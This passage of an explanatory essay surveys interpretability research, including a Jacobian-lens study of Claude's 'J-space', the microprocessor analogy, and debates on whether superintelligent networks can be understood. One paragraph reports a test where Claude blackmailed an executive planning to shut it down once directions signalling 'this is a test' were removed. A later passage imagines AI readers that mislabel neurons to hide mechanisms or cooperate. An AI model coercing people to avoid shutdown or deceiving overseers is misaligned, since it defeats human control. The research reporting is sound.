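Here norm is the model's usual rescaling. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Averaging is important because a direction might lead to the word "spider" in one unusual sentence for reasons that have little to do with spiders. If a small push along that direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in that sentence and doesn't change it in 99 others, the average increase is only 0.02.

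The lens gives a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. The J-space contains the activations that combine only a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word wasn't in the question or the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer in 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions. The Dallas experiment provided the same kind of evidence, but it required training a transcoder first to find the features.

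To test whether the J-space has a special role, the researchers also built directions for the middle step of such questions without using the lens. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the part inside gave the expected answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for the part outside. When they prevented the part outside from changing the J-space, its success rate fell to 6 per cent.

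An experiment shows the difference between using information and being able to report it. Researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. So Claude must also represent the language outside the J-space, and that information is enough to write Spanish but doesn't determine its answers to questions about the language.

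Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position also impaired some abilities much more than others. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero, but Claude could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical or a review was positive. The removal harmed its maths much less when it could write out the steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep them all in the J-space.

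The J-space also has limited room. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time. Many more words could appear together if they came from one category, such as animals, and these included animals that hadn't yet appeared in the list. The researchers think the model is representing the category rather than remembering dozens of separate animals.

In the brain, information is thought to enter the workspace suddenly, in a process called ignition. The researchers tested for this by giving Claude a mixture of the numbers that represent two countries, such as 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the mixture. From just over a third of the way through the model, they switched sharply from one country to the other. It isn't clear whether this involves the same kind of competition as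 in the brain.

Other parts of the comparison fit less well. The brain's workspace sends information back to the processes that supplied it, whereas a transformer passes information forward through its layers. The researchers also didn't find clearly separate specialised processes like those in the theory. They suggest one could define a task as automatic for a language model if it doesn't depend on the J-space, but the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition. The Spanish experiment is better evidence for that claim because it compares tasks that need the same information.

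The lens also misses things. It has directions only for single tokens, so it shows "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) as two separate words. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps gave the right answer in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength. Swaps of number words worked particularly badly, perhaps because the model represents them in a way that the lens can't detect.

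Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say the study was still changing while they discussed it with one of its authors, partly because of their questions. Their involvement probably made the comparison with neuroscience more careful, but it wasn't an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* repeats a small example on an open model and concludes that the study doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

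### Better access, but no anatomy

Researchers have far better access to a network than to a brain. Quiroga's team could record only where doctors had placed electrodes for medical reasons, but researchers can record every activation in a network and change any of them. They can also repeat a run exactly by using the same input and settings, so any difference after an intervention must come from that intervention. A person's attention and memories are different when an experiment is repeated. A brain can also reorganise after an injury, whereas a network's weights stay fixed during the experiment.

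Gurnee and colleagues used this access in a test where Claude could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that Claude recognised the situation as a test. They removed those directions and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, compared with none when the directions were present. Neuroscientists cannot run a comparable experiment on people, because they cannot remove a specific suspicion from someone's mind and then repeat the same situation many times.

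Networks are also harder to map than brains because they have no anatomy that marks out regions. Hubel and Wiesel found that neighbouring cells tended to respond most strongly to similar angles. The fusiform face area is in roughly the same place in different people, so researchers who find it in one person know where to look in the next. The neurons in an MLP layer have no such order. Swapping neuron 12 with neuron 4,000, along with all their weights, would not change the model's behaviour.

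A network's layers and attention heads are divisions that engineers chose before training. Depth still gives some guidance, since the J-space is active mainly in the middle layers. But neurons that work together can be anywhere within a layer, so researchers have to find them by their activity, weights or effects.

### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Complete access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) demonstrated this by applying neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game system. Engineers understand the chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could compare the results with the right answer.

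Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected. This gave Jonas and Kording a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. They chose *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three kinds of "behaviour", although the simulation only started the games, with nobody playing.

The researchers disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game could draw its first picture. About 45 per cent of the transistors made no difference, and nearly as many stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. A neuroscientist who found a brain area that affected only one ability might say the area was specialised for that ability. The same reasoning would imply that some of the chip's transistors are specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

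Transistors carry out small general operations, such as part of an addition, so a single game can depend on a transistor that isn't specific to it. Suppose *Donkey Kong* has to subtract two numbers before it can draw its first picture and the other two games don't. Disabling a transistor needed for subtraction would then stop only *Donkey Kong*, but it would also stop any fourth game that used subtraction. The lesion result would be correct for the three games tested but almost useless for explaining what the transistor does.

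Other methods also gave results that looked meaningful. Some transistors switched more often when the last point drawn on the screen had a certain brightness, much as Hubel and Wiesel's cells responded most to certain angles. None of the examples Jonas and Kording examined directly helped set the brightness, and they were probably responding to different stages of the game. Average activity in different parts of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were side effects of the computation.

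Jonas and Kording also searched for patterns across all the transistors at once and reduced their activity to six components. Two followed the chip's clock signals, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but finding them doesn't tell you that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result, which is what a computer science course would teach.

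Jonas and Kording deliberately kept the experiment simple, and they describe it as a test of the "naïve use" of these methods. Brain areas may be more specialised than parts of a chip. Better experiments would also have helped. Disabling transistors would have revealed more about addition if the chip had been performing the same addition over and over. They could also have searched for a circuit that adds, had they known that chips contain them.

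### The worm's wiring diagram

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is biology's closest parallel to the chip experiment. It has only 302 neurons, and in 1986 researchers published a nearly complete diagram of their connections, traced from thousands of microscope images. But He and colleagues point out that the diagram alone was not enough to explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

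A wiring diagram leaves out much of what neurons do. It doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another, and often doesn't show whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. Neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they have no direct connection to. In 2023, Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm C. elegans one at a time and measured how the others responded. The responses differed substantially from predictions based on the wiring.

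The diagram was still useful when combined with interventions. In the 1980s, Chalfie and colleagues used it to identify neurons that might make a worm move away from a light touch. They killed the candidates with a laser and checked which worms stopped responding properly. This gave them a circuit for one behaviour, in the same sense that researchers now find circuits in language models.

A neural network's weights give the sign and strength of every connection, and researchers know exactly what each neuron does with its inputs, so they don't face the worm's problem of missing information. The chip is therefore the closer comparison. Jonas and Kording knew how every transistor worked and was connected, but their methods still didn't lead them to an explanation.

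### Lessons for circuit research

Removing language units from a model is open to much the same criticism as disabling transistors. It shows that the units are necessary, but they could be doing something general that any sentence depends on. Removing random units is a useful comparison, but those units may be less active or less important to everything the model does. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) therefore sets out to also compare the selected units with the least active ones, in models with up to 90 billion parameters.

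Replacing information is a much better test than removing it. If you think part of the chip holds one of the numbers in an addition, you can change that number from 3 to 4 and check whether the answer rises from 8 to 9. Calling something a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" doesn't let you predict anything so specific. When researchers replaced Texas with California in Claude, or "spider" with "ant", they made specific predictions that could have failed. These experiments largely answer the worry that a feature is merely active at the same time as the computation that matters.

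Attribution graphs have the same limitation as testing a microprocessor on only three games. Each graph covers one prompt, and a feature that seems specific to that prompt may have a more general job. If researchers had seen Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 only in a journal reference, they might have called it a citation feature.

Like the six components of the chip's activity, features can also correspond to something real without explaining the computation. Korznikov and colleagues exposed a similar weakness when they tested autoencoders on artificial data. Both this test and Goodfire's test of circuit tracing on a known mechanism follow Jonas and Kording's advice to try a method on a system researchers already understand before trusting it on one they don't.

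Jonas and Kording also describe a demanding standard for understanding one part of a system, which is to know it well enough to replace it with an artificial part. The handmade curve detectors in InceptionV1 came close to meeting this standard, but the Dallas circuit hasn't passed such a test.

Even many well-tested circuits might not explain a whole model. An engineer can explain the 6502 microprocessor without discussing each transistor because its designers organised it into registers, an arithmetic unit and other parts with clear functions. Researchers studying Claude still group features by hand, and they don't know whether training has produced larger parts that are equally easy to describe.

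## Arguments that a superintelligent network cannot be fully understood

More research may reveal larger parts of language models that are as easy to describe as a chip's registers. But some people argue that no amount of research would let us fully understand a system far more intelligent than its makers. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes two such claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

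He uses "unexplainability" to mean that for certain decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". An explanation has to be simpler than the system to be useful, but simplifying it makes it less accurate. He uses "incomprehensibility" to mean that for certain decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

Read strictly, the two definitions describe the same situation, since an explanation that no human can understand isn't comprehensible. But he bases his argument for unexplainability on the size of the system, and his argument for incomprehensibility on the limits of the human mind.

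Both claims concern only certain decisions of a superintelligent system that acts in new and unrestricted domains. Yampolskiy accepts that people can understand a program that plays noughts and crosses, and he expects a range of systems between that program and a superintelligent one. Even if he is right, people might understand most of what a superintelligent network does, though a single decision that nobody could explain would rule out full comprehension.

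### Does an explanation have to include everything?

The argument from size has three steps:

1. A decision depends on everything in the system that contributed to it.
2. An explanation that omits any of these contributions is inaccurate.
3. An explanation that omits nothing is a copy of the system, which people can't understand.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a neural network that uses a hundred facts about a person to decide whether to approve a mortgage. Listing all hundred facts and all the network's weights would not help the applicant. An explanation could list just the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

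The accuracy of the short explanation depends on what it is meant to explain. Suppose the network adds up points and approves anyone with more than 2. An applicant gets 3 points for income and 1.5 for repayment history, and the other 98 facts can change the total by at most 1 in either direction. The total must then be between 3.5 and 5.5, so income and repayment history guarantee approval. An explanation that gives these two facts and the limit on the rest is completely accurate about the decision, although it doesn't give the exact score.

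It would fail for an applicant who gets 2.2 points from the same two facts, because the total could be anything from 1.2 to 3.2. Explaining this decision would also take some of the 98 facts, and perhaps all of them. So the second step of the argument is wrong as a general rule but can be right in borderline cases. Real networks also combine facts in more complicated ways than adding points, and researchers usually don't know how much the omitted parts could matter.

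Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar example in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A car's differential lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds. If you understand its gears, you can predict exactly how the wheels turn while the gears mesh, but not what happens when the teeth wear down and slip. A simulation of every atom would predict both. The gear explanation is still good, because it is precise about what it covers and you can tell where it stops applying.

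Most explanations of neural networks don't yet come with such clear limits. For example, the autoencoder feature for words that start with S was inactive on "short", and its label gave no indication of this exception.

### Can a trained network be compressed?

Yampolskiy supports his argument with a proven fact about lossless compression, which shortens data without losing any of it. One can write a model and its decision as a string of ones and zeros, and some strings have no shorter description. For example, there are eight strings of three digits but only seven shorter ones, including the empty string. If all eight had shorter descriptions, at least two would have to share one, and you couldn't tell which was meant. The same is true at any length, and fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more.

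The mathematics is right, but nearly all of those strings are random noise, and a trained network isn't a random string. English text stored on a computer is also a string of ones and zeros, and ordinary software compresses it easily. To apply the argument to a network, one would have to show that its weights are like noise.

Some networks can be compressed losslessly without becoming easier to understand. Suppose a network learns a board game only by playing against itself, using a training program that always gives the same result from the same random seed. The rules of the game, the program and the seed are then enough to reproduce every weight exactly. This description might be thousands of times shorter than the network, but it would tell you almost nothing about how the network chooses a move. Similarly, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's zip file was no easier to understand than the original.

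According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), researchers have also found that language models contain many independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing. Once you understand one cluster, you can describe the others briefly. But this repetition makes experiments harder, because removing one cluster may have no effect while the rest keep working.

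Yampolskiy considers a system that makes only decisions it can explain. He objects that these wouldn't always be the best decisions, which could be dangerous. This drawback could be large or small, but it doesn't make explanation impossible.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a more practical argument based on compression in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation of that length would be about a billion times shorter than the model. They argue that if such an explanation existed, the model itself could probably be far smaller and simpler.

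This doesn't follow, because a short explanation of how something works need not replace it. A printed telephone directory might list a million numbers, and one sentence can explain how to use it, but you still need the directory to find a number. Similarly, a model that stores millions of facts may look them all up in much the same way. The explanation can also be much longer than a paragraph. A thousand thick textbooks hold roughly a gigabyte of text, and people work with bodies of knowledge much larger than that.

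Hendrycks and Hiscott are more convincing about unusual cases. They say much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers. A summary is most likely to leave out these situations, and they are often the dangerous ones. The mortgage applicant with 2.2 points is a small example, since the two-fact explanation works for everyone except the applicants who are hardest to decide on.

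### Explanations beyond any human

The argument from human limits also has three steps:

1. The ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that the decision is correct.
2. Such proofs can be arbitrarily long and complex.
3. Human memory, attention and intelligence are limited, so some proofs are beyond everyone.

Yampolskiy illustrates the first step with a chess program that explains why it sacrificed its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. But this proof only explains why the sacrifice is a good move. The program might have chosen it because the position resembled others it had won, without finding the checkmate. Interpretability researchers want to know how the program chose, and they can't learn that from a proof that the move is correct.

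The same confusion affects his use of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that in any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements have no proof. Yampolskiy matches decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He admits that this matching may not preserve what the decisions mean. A simpler problem is that a network also turns an input into an output through a finite series of additions, multiplications and other simple steps. Writing them all down proves that the network gives that output, so what it did can always be proved. The proof might be far too long for anyone to read, but Gödel's theorem doesn't concern the length of proofs.

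The remaining argument rests on the limits of human minds. Yampolskiy notes that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. He compares a superintelligence explaining itself to an adult who tells a five-year-old where babies come from and has to simplify so much that little of the truth remains. He also predicts that nobody could grasp a concept that requires an IQ above 250, because no one has ever scored that high.

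An IQ score mainly ranks people against one another. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, which would be about one person in 10²³, so the number doesn't identify any particular level of difficulty. The five-year-old will also understand the full answer later, partly by growing up and partly by learning the ideas in between. These points don't show that people can learn every concept a superintelligence might use. Chess allows a direct test, since grandmasters can try to learn from programs that beat them.

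Whether a system can be fully understood depends heavily on what counts as understanding. In *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as their example of a system that people fully understood. Its engineers could explain what every number in it meant and predict with some confidence how changing the number would affect its play.

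Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 11,000 years to review a single move. A complete explanation of that move is beyond any human by Yampolskiy's definition, but the engineers understood the program completely by Yudkowsky and Soares' standard, because they knew the rules that produce all its moves.

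Yudkowsky and Soares' standard is closer to what scientists normally mean by understanding, and it fits the idea of full comprehension. Nobody knows whether a superintelligent network would have rules like Deep Blue's, but if it did, people could understand it even if the computations behind its decisions were too long for anyone to trace.

### Sharing the work

Yampolskiy's definition also depends on whether one human could understand the whole explanation, but people often share the work of understanding. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of an important part of algebra, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred mathematicians. Probably no one has checked every page. Mathematicians trust it because different specialists have checked different parts, and it is clear which results each part takes from the others. Such proofs can still contain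 unnoticed mistakes. Mathematicians announced this one as complete in the early 1980s, but it had a serious gap that two of them filled only in 2004.

How well this would work for a network depends on how far its parts can be understood separately. Imagine a network with ten million neurons, about seven and a half times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has. Suppose every neuron has a correct label and you can read one in ten seconds. Reading them all would take

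10,000,000 × 10 seconds = 100,000,000 seconds

or more than three years without a break. A thousand people could do it in less than a week of ordinary working days.

But neurons also act together. Ten million neurons form

(10,000,000 × 9,999,999) / 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹³

pairs. At ten seconds each, the pairs would take one person nearly 16 million years and a thousand people nearly 16,000 years. If only one pair in a million mattered, those thousand people could read about the important pairs in about three and a half working weeks, but somebody would have to find them first.

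A large number of pairs doesn't by itself make a system impossible to understand. The 3,510 main transistors of the 6502 microprocessor form more than six million pairs, but engineers can explain the chip in terms of a few larger parts. The calculation for the network is discouraging only if the network has no such parts, and nobody has established whether it has them.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

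Researchers might use a computer to search for important groups of neurons. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is for a computer to find a sufficient circuit, which is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed.

The number of possible sets quickly becomes too large to try them all. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small uses 26 of its 144 attention heads, and there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads from 144. A cleverer method might skip most of these, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that many searches of this kind are NP-hard. An efficient method that always worked for an NP-hard search could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists have failed to solve efficiently for decades.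 Most experts believe that no such method exists.

| Question about a network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does a sufficient circuit below a certain size exist for one input? | NP-hard |
| Does one circuit below that size work for every possible input? | Harder still, as far as anyone knows |
| Would removing a small set of neurons change the output for one input? | NP-hard |
| Which neurons are active on all of these inputs and none of those? | Easy |
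| Which sufficient circuit contains at least one neuron it can't do without? | Easy for one input |

Finding the smallest circuit is still hard when the network is shallow, and so is finding a circuit that is only close to the smallest possible size. Explaining a decision by a few of its inputs, as in the mortgage example, is also NP-hard if the explanation has to be below a certain size, even for a network with one hidden layer.

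The last question in the table is easy because it requires much less. Suppose you remove the neurons one at a time in any fixed order. The full network gives the right output and an empty one usually doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron must change the output from right to wrong. The neurons that remain just before this point form a sufficient circuit, and the next neuron to be removed is essential to it. You can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 24 tests even for ten million neurons. The resulting circuit could still contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

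Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why automatic methods find interesting circuits but differ in which ones they find. A common method tests components one at a time and removes those with little effect on the output. It is probably too fast to solve the NP-hard problem, but it suits the easier one.

These worst-case results mean that, if the experts are right, no efficient method works for every network, but any particular network could still be easy to analyze. Proofs of this kind typically construct a network that encodes a difficult logic puzzle, and training may never produce such a network. People also routinely solve NP-hard problems in planning and chip design, because the cases they meet have helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues themselves point out that researchers could translate some searches for circuits into a well-studied logic problem for which good software exists.

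Adolfi and colleagues are not optimistic that trained networks are among the easy cases. Existing methods often find circuits that don't match the network's behaviour or contain unnecessary parts, and Adolfi and colleagues take this as evidence that real networks are hard too. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since the methods might be poor, or the behaviour in question might not have a small circuit. The proofs also require the circuit to reproduce the network's output exactly, while researchers usually accept a close match. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how relaxing this requirement would affect their results.

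Full comprehension requires knowing how a network behaves on every input, which is much harder to check than how it behaves on one. You can check that a circuit works for one input by running it once. But a network that takes just 50 yes-or-no inputs has about 10¹⁵ cases, and nobody knows an efficient way, for every network, to check a claim that a circuit works in all of them. Yampolskiy's argument is about human minds, but this limit would also apply to a superintelligent reader.

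### Studying higher-level properties instead

Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather not start from neurons and circuits, mainly because they see large networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through many weak connections. The behaviour of such a system depends more on how its parts are organised than on any one part. Meteorologists predict the weather without following individual molecules, and psychologists explain decisions without adding up the contribution of every neuron. People often can't explain even their own choices, such as why they parked in one space and not the one beside it.

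Hendrycks and Hiscott add that interpretability has a poor record. They mention a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Researchers at DeepMind spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the parts they found explained the model's behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should receive fewer resources. Their examples leave out the attribution graphs that Anthropic had published earlier that year, including the successful swaps of Texas for other places.

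Hendrycks and Hiscott propose working from the top down with representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers find a pattern associated with a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it to change the model's behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that this approach has made models more honest, more resistant to attacks and less able to use dangerous knowledge. They also point out that removing whole layers often has little effect on a model's behaviour, which suggests that individual parts matter less than the overall organisation.

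Meteorologists can ignore molecules because temperature and pressure sum up what matters about them, and known physical laws connect these quantities. The comparison with weather is less helpful than it looks because researchers don't yet have such quantities or laws for what a language model has learned. A pattern for honesty is also a summary, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about unusual cases applies to their own method. That method might work on nearly all prompts and fail on the few that matter most.

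The two approaches are closer than this dispute implies. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reply that the parts of a mechanism don't have to be the smallest ones. Biologists explain an animal through its organs, the organs through cells and the cells through molecules, and none of these explanations is more real than the others. They also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, since a researcher who wants to control a model may need a different division from one who wants to detect deception. If they are right, fully understanding a network would probably mean having several connected explanations at different levels, and finding different features with different autoencoders wouldn't necessarily be a failure.

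### Reasons to expect a science

Yudkowsky and Soares are among the best-known pessimists about superintelligence, but they believe people could understand intelligence in principle. Scientists once wrongly thought that chemistry and physics could never explain life. Intelligence also shows regularities. The brains that evolved to make stone axes later designed nuclear reactors without a new brain area for reactors, so there must be something general to understand. Some people with amnesia repeatedly tell the same joke in the same words, which suggests that a stable process produces it.

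These are reasons to expect general principles of intelligence, but they don't show that people could explain a particular network. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They say a large language model may have no description that is both short and complete, because the same behaviour might come from machinery in a thousand different places. They compare this with fire, which chemists understand very well, although nobody can predict which piece of a burning log will become the first ember to float away.

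They also guess, without claiming to have calculated it, that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be to solve the big problems in AI. They conclude that nobody should try to turn a system like ChatGPT into a superintelligence. They don't consider the research pointless, and say they once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to do so.

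Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that part of such a theory is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics because it would describe how a network changes during training, as physics describes how objects move. They see the obstacle as complexity, because nothing about training is hidden.

One of their examples is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. The best value normally falls as a network gets wider, so researchers would have to repeat an expensive search for it on each large model. Theorists worked out how to scale the network's settings with its width so that the best value stays nearly the same, and engineers can now find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues also describe image generators with quite different designs that produce almost identical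 pictures from the same random noise. If different networks tend to learn the same things, an explanation of one may apply to others, although how similar two networks look depends on how researchers measure similarity.

This is good evidence that training follows laws people can discover. But the theory is mainly about averages, and Simon and colleagues don't want it to describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world. The theory might predict a model's average error very accurately without predicting what the model does on one rare input in a billion. It also wouldn't explain what a feature means. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect to need both. One of their open questions is how to define a feature.

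Interpretability researchers also disagree about how much of a network they can hope to understand. In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the goal as something like an extremely accurate MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda compared interpretability to biology and said that networks may be too complex for people ever to understand fully. He thinks the field can still be very useful, as biology is.

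### AI readers and who checks them

AI systems could take over much of the reading. If an AI reader also needed ten seconds per label, 10,000 copies could read ten million labels in less than three hours. Reading all the pairs would still take them nearly 1,600 years, so they would need a good way to choose which pairs to examine.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an early example from 2024. Llama 3.1 8B, like other models at the time, wrongly gave 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce had trained another AI to write short English summaries of what activated different parts of the model. According to the summaries, some of the parts most active on this question were associated with the September 11 attacks, other dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded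 the work but noted that a similar mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

Yampolskiy argues that AI readers wouldn't solve the problem. An exact explanation would be as complicated as the network, and a second AI that received a copy would find it just as hard to explain. But an AI reader doesn't have to understand the whole network or pass on everything it knows. It can search for a mechanism and give people a claim they can test. The people at Transluce's demonstration didn't have to trust the summaries, because they could see the answer change.

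Checking that an AI reader has missed nothing is much harder. Suppose people test 1,000 labels chosen at random from the ten million and find no errors. They can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of all the labels, or 30,000, are wrong. But a dangerous mechanism might involve only a few neurons.

The AI reader might also be dishonest. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced system could tell people convincing lies tailored to what each of them can understand. To hide one mechanism, the AI reader would only need to mislabel the neurons involved, and a random check would probably miss them. Using several AI readers built by different groups would help if they made different mistakes, but it would help less if they had learned from the same data or had a reason to cooperate.

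Simon and colleagues consider the objection that it is pointless for people to develop a theory because AI will understand itself first. They expect the main discoveries to come from people working with AI. They also argue that some humans will have to oversee AI systems unless people are willing to let those systems police themselves, and that a theory humans can understand would help with this oversight.

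## Teaching grandmasters what a superhuman chess program knows

Yampolskiy predicted that a superintelligent system would use concepts no person could grasp. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, so researchers can test a small version of that claim by checking whether strong players can learn a program's concepts. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero suits this test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It therefore developed any concepts it shares with human players independently, and it may also have found some that people missed.

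Researchers from DeepMind and the University of Oxford looked for such ideas inside AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They described the work in a 2023 preprint and published the final version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

### Finding a concept in the activations

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network rates the possible moves in a position and estimates who will win. The search uses these ratings to explore how the game might continue. It produces a preferred line of play and many lines rated less promising.

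The researchers assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's activations, as many researchers do for language models. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it contains more of some concept, the activations along that line should point further in the concept's direction. The researchers therefore looked for a direction *v* that makes

‖*v*‖₁ as small as possible, with *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ after every move *t*

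Here *z*⁺ₜ is the list of a layer's activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ is the same list for a rejected line. The dot product multiplies each activation by its weight in *v* and adds the results. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small leaves most weights at zero.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with these activations:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line |
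|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | 5 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| After move 2 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 2 |

A direction with all its weights at zero would satisfy the condition as written, so we require the preferred line to score at least 1 more than the rejected line after each move. Neuron 1 separates the lines well after the first move, but after the second it is more active on the rejected line. Neuron 2 is more active on the preferred line after both moves. The smallest weights that work are 0 for neuron 1 and 0.5 for neuron 2. The preferred line then scores 1.5 against 0.5 after the first move, and 2 against 1 after the second.

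One of the layers the researchers used has 16,384 neurons, so many directions could fit a single pair of lines. To narrow them down, they also compared the preferred line with others that branched off from it later. When AlphaZero seemed to prefer a line because it avoided something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

### Keeping what is new and learnable

Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers searched only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the other.

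The researchers then tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to match the final version's move ratings on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on a concept's own examples learned to play its positions faster. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

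The last filter was for novelty. The researchers found the main directions in which the network's activations varied on AlphaZero's games, and separately on games between grandmasters. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would pass both filters.

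A broader comparison also suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. In the layer with 16,384 neurons, positions from its games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from human games. But to count as "new", a concept only has to fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones, so grandmasters might already know it but rarely use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts often combine ideas that players already know.

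### The four grandmasters

According to the paper, all four participants held or had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

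| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16. Together, the players went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

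The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The researchers report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. With an error of 0.3, the gain would still be larger than chance usually produces, but the evidence is weaker than the researchers suggest.

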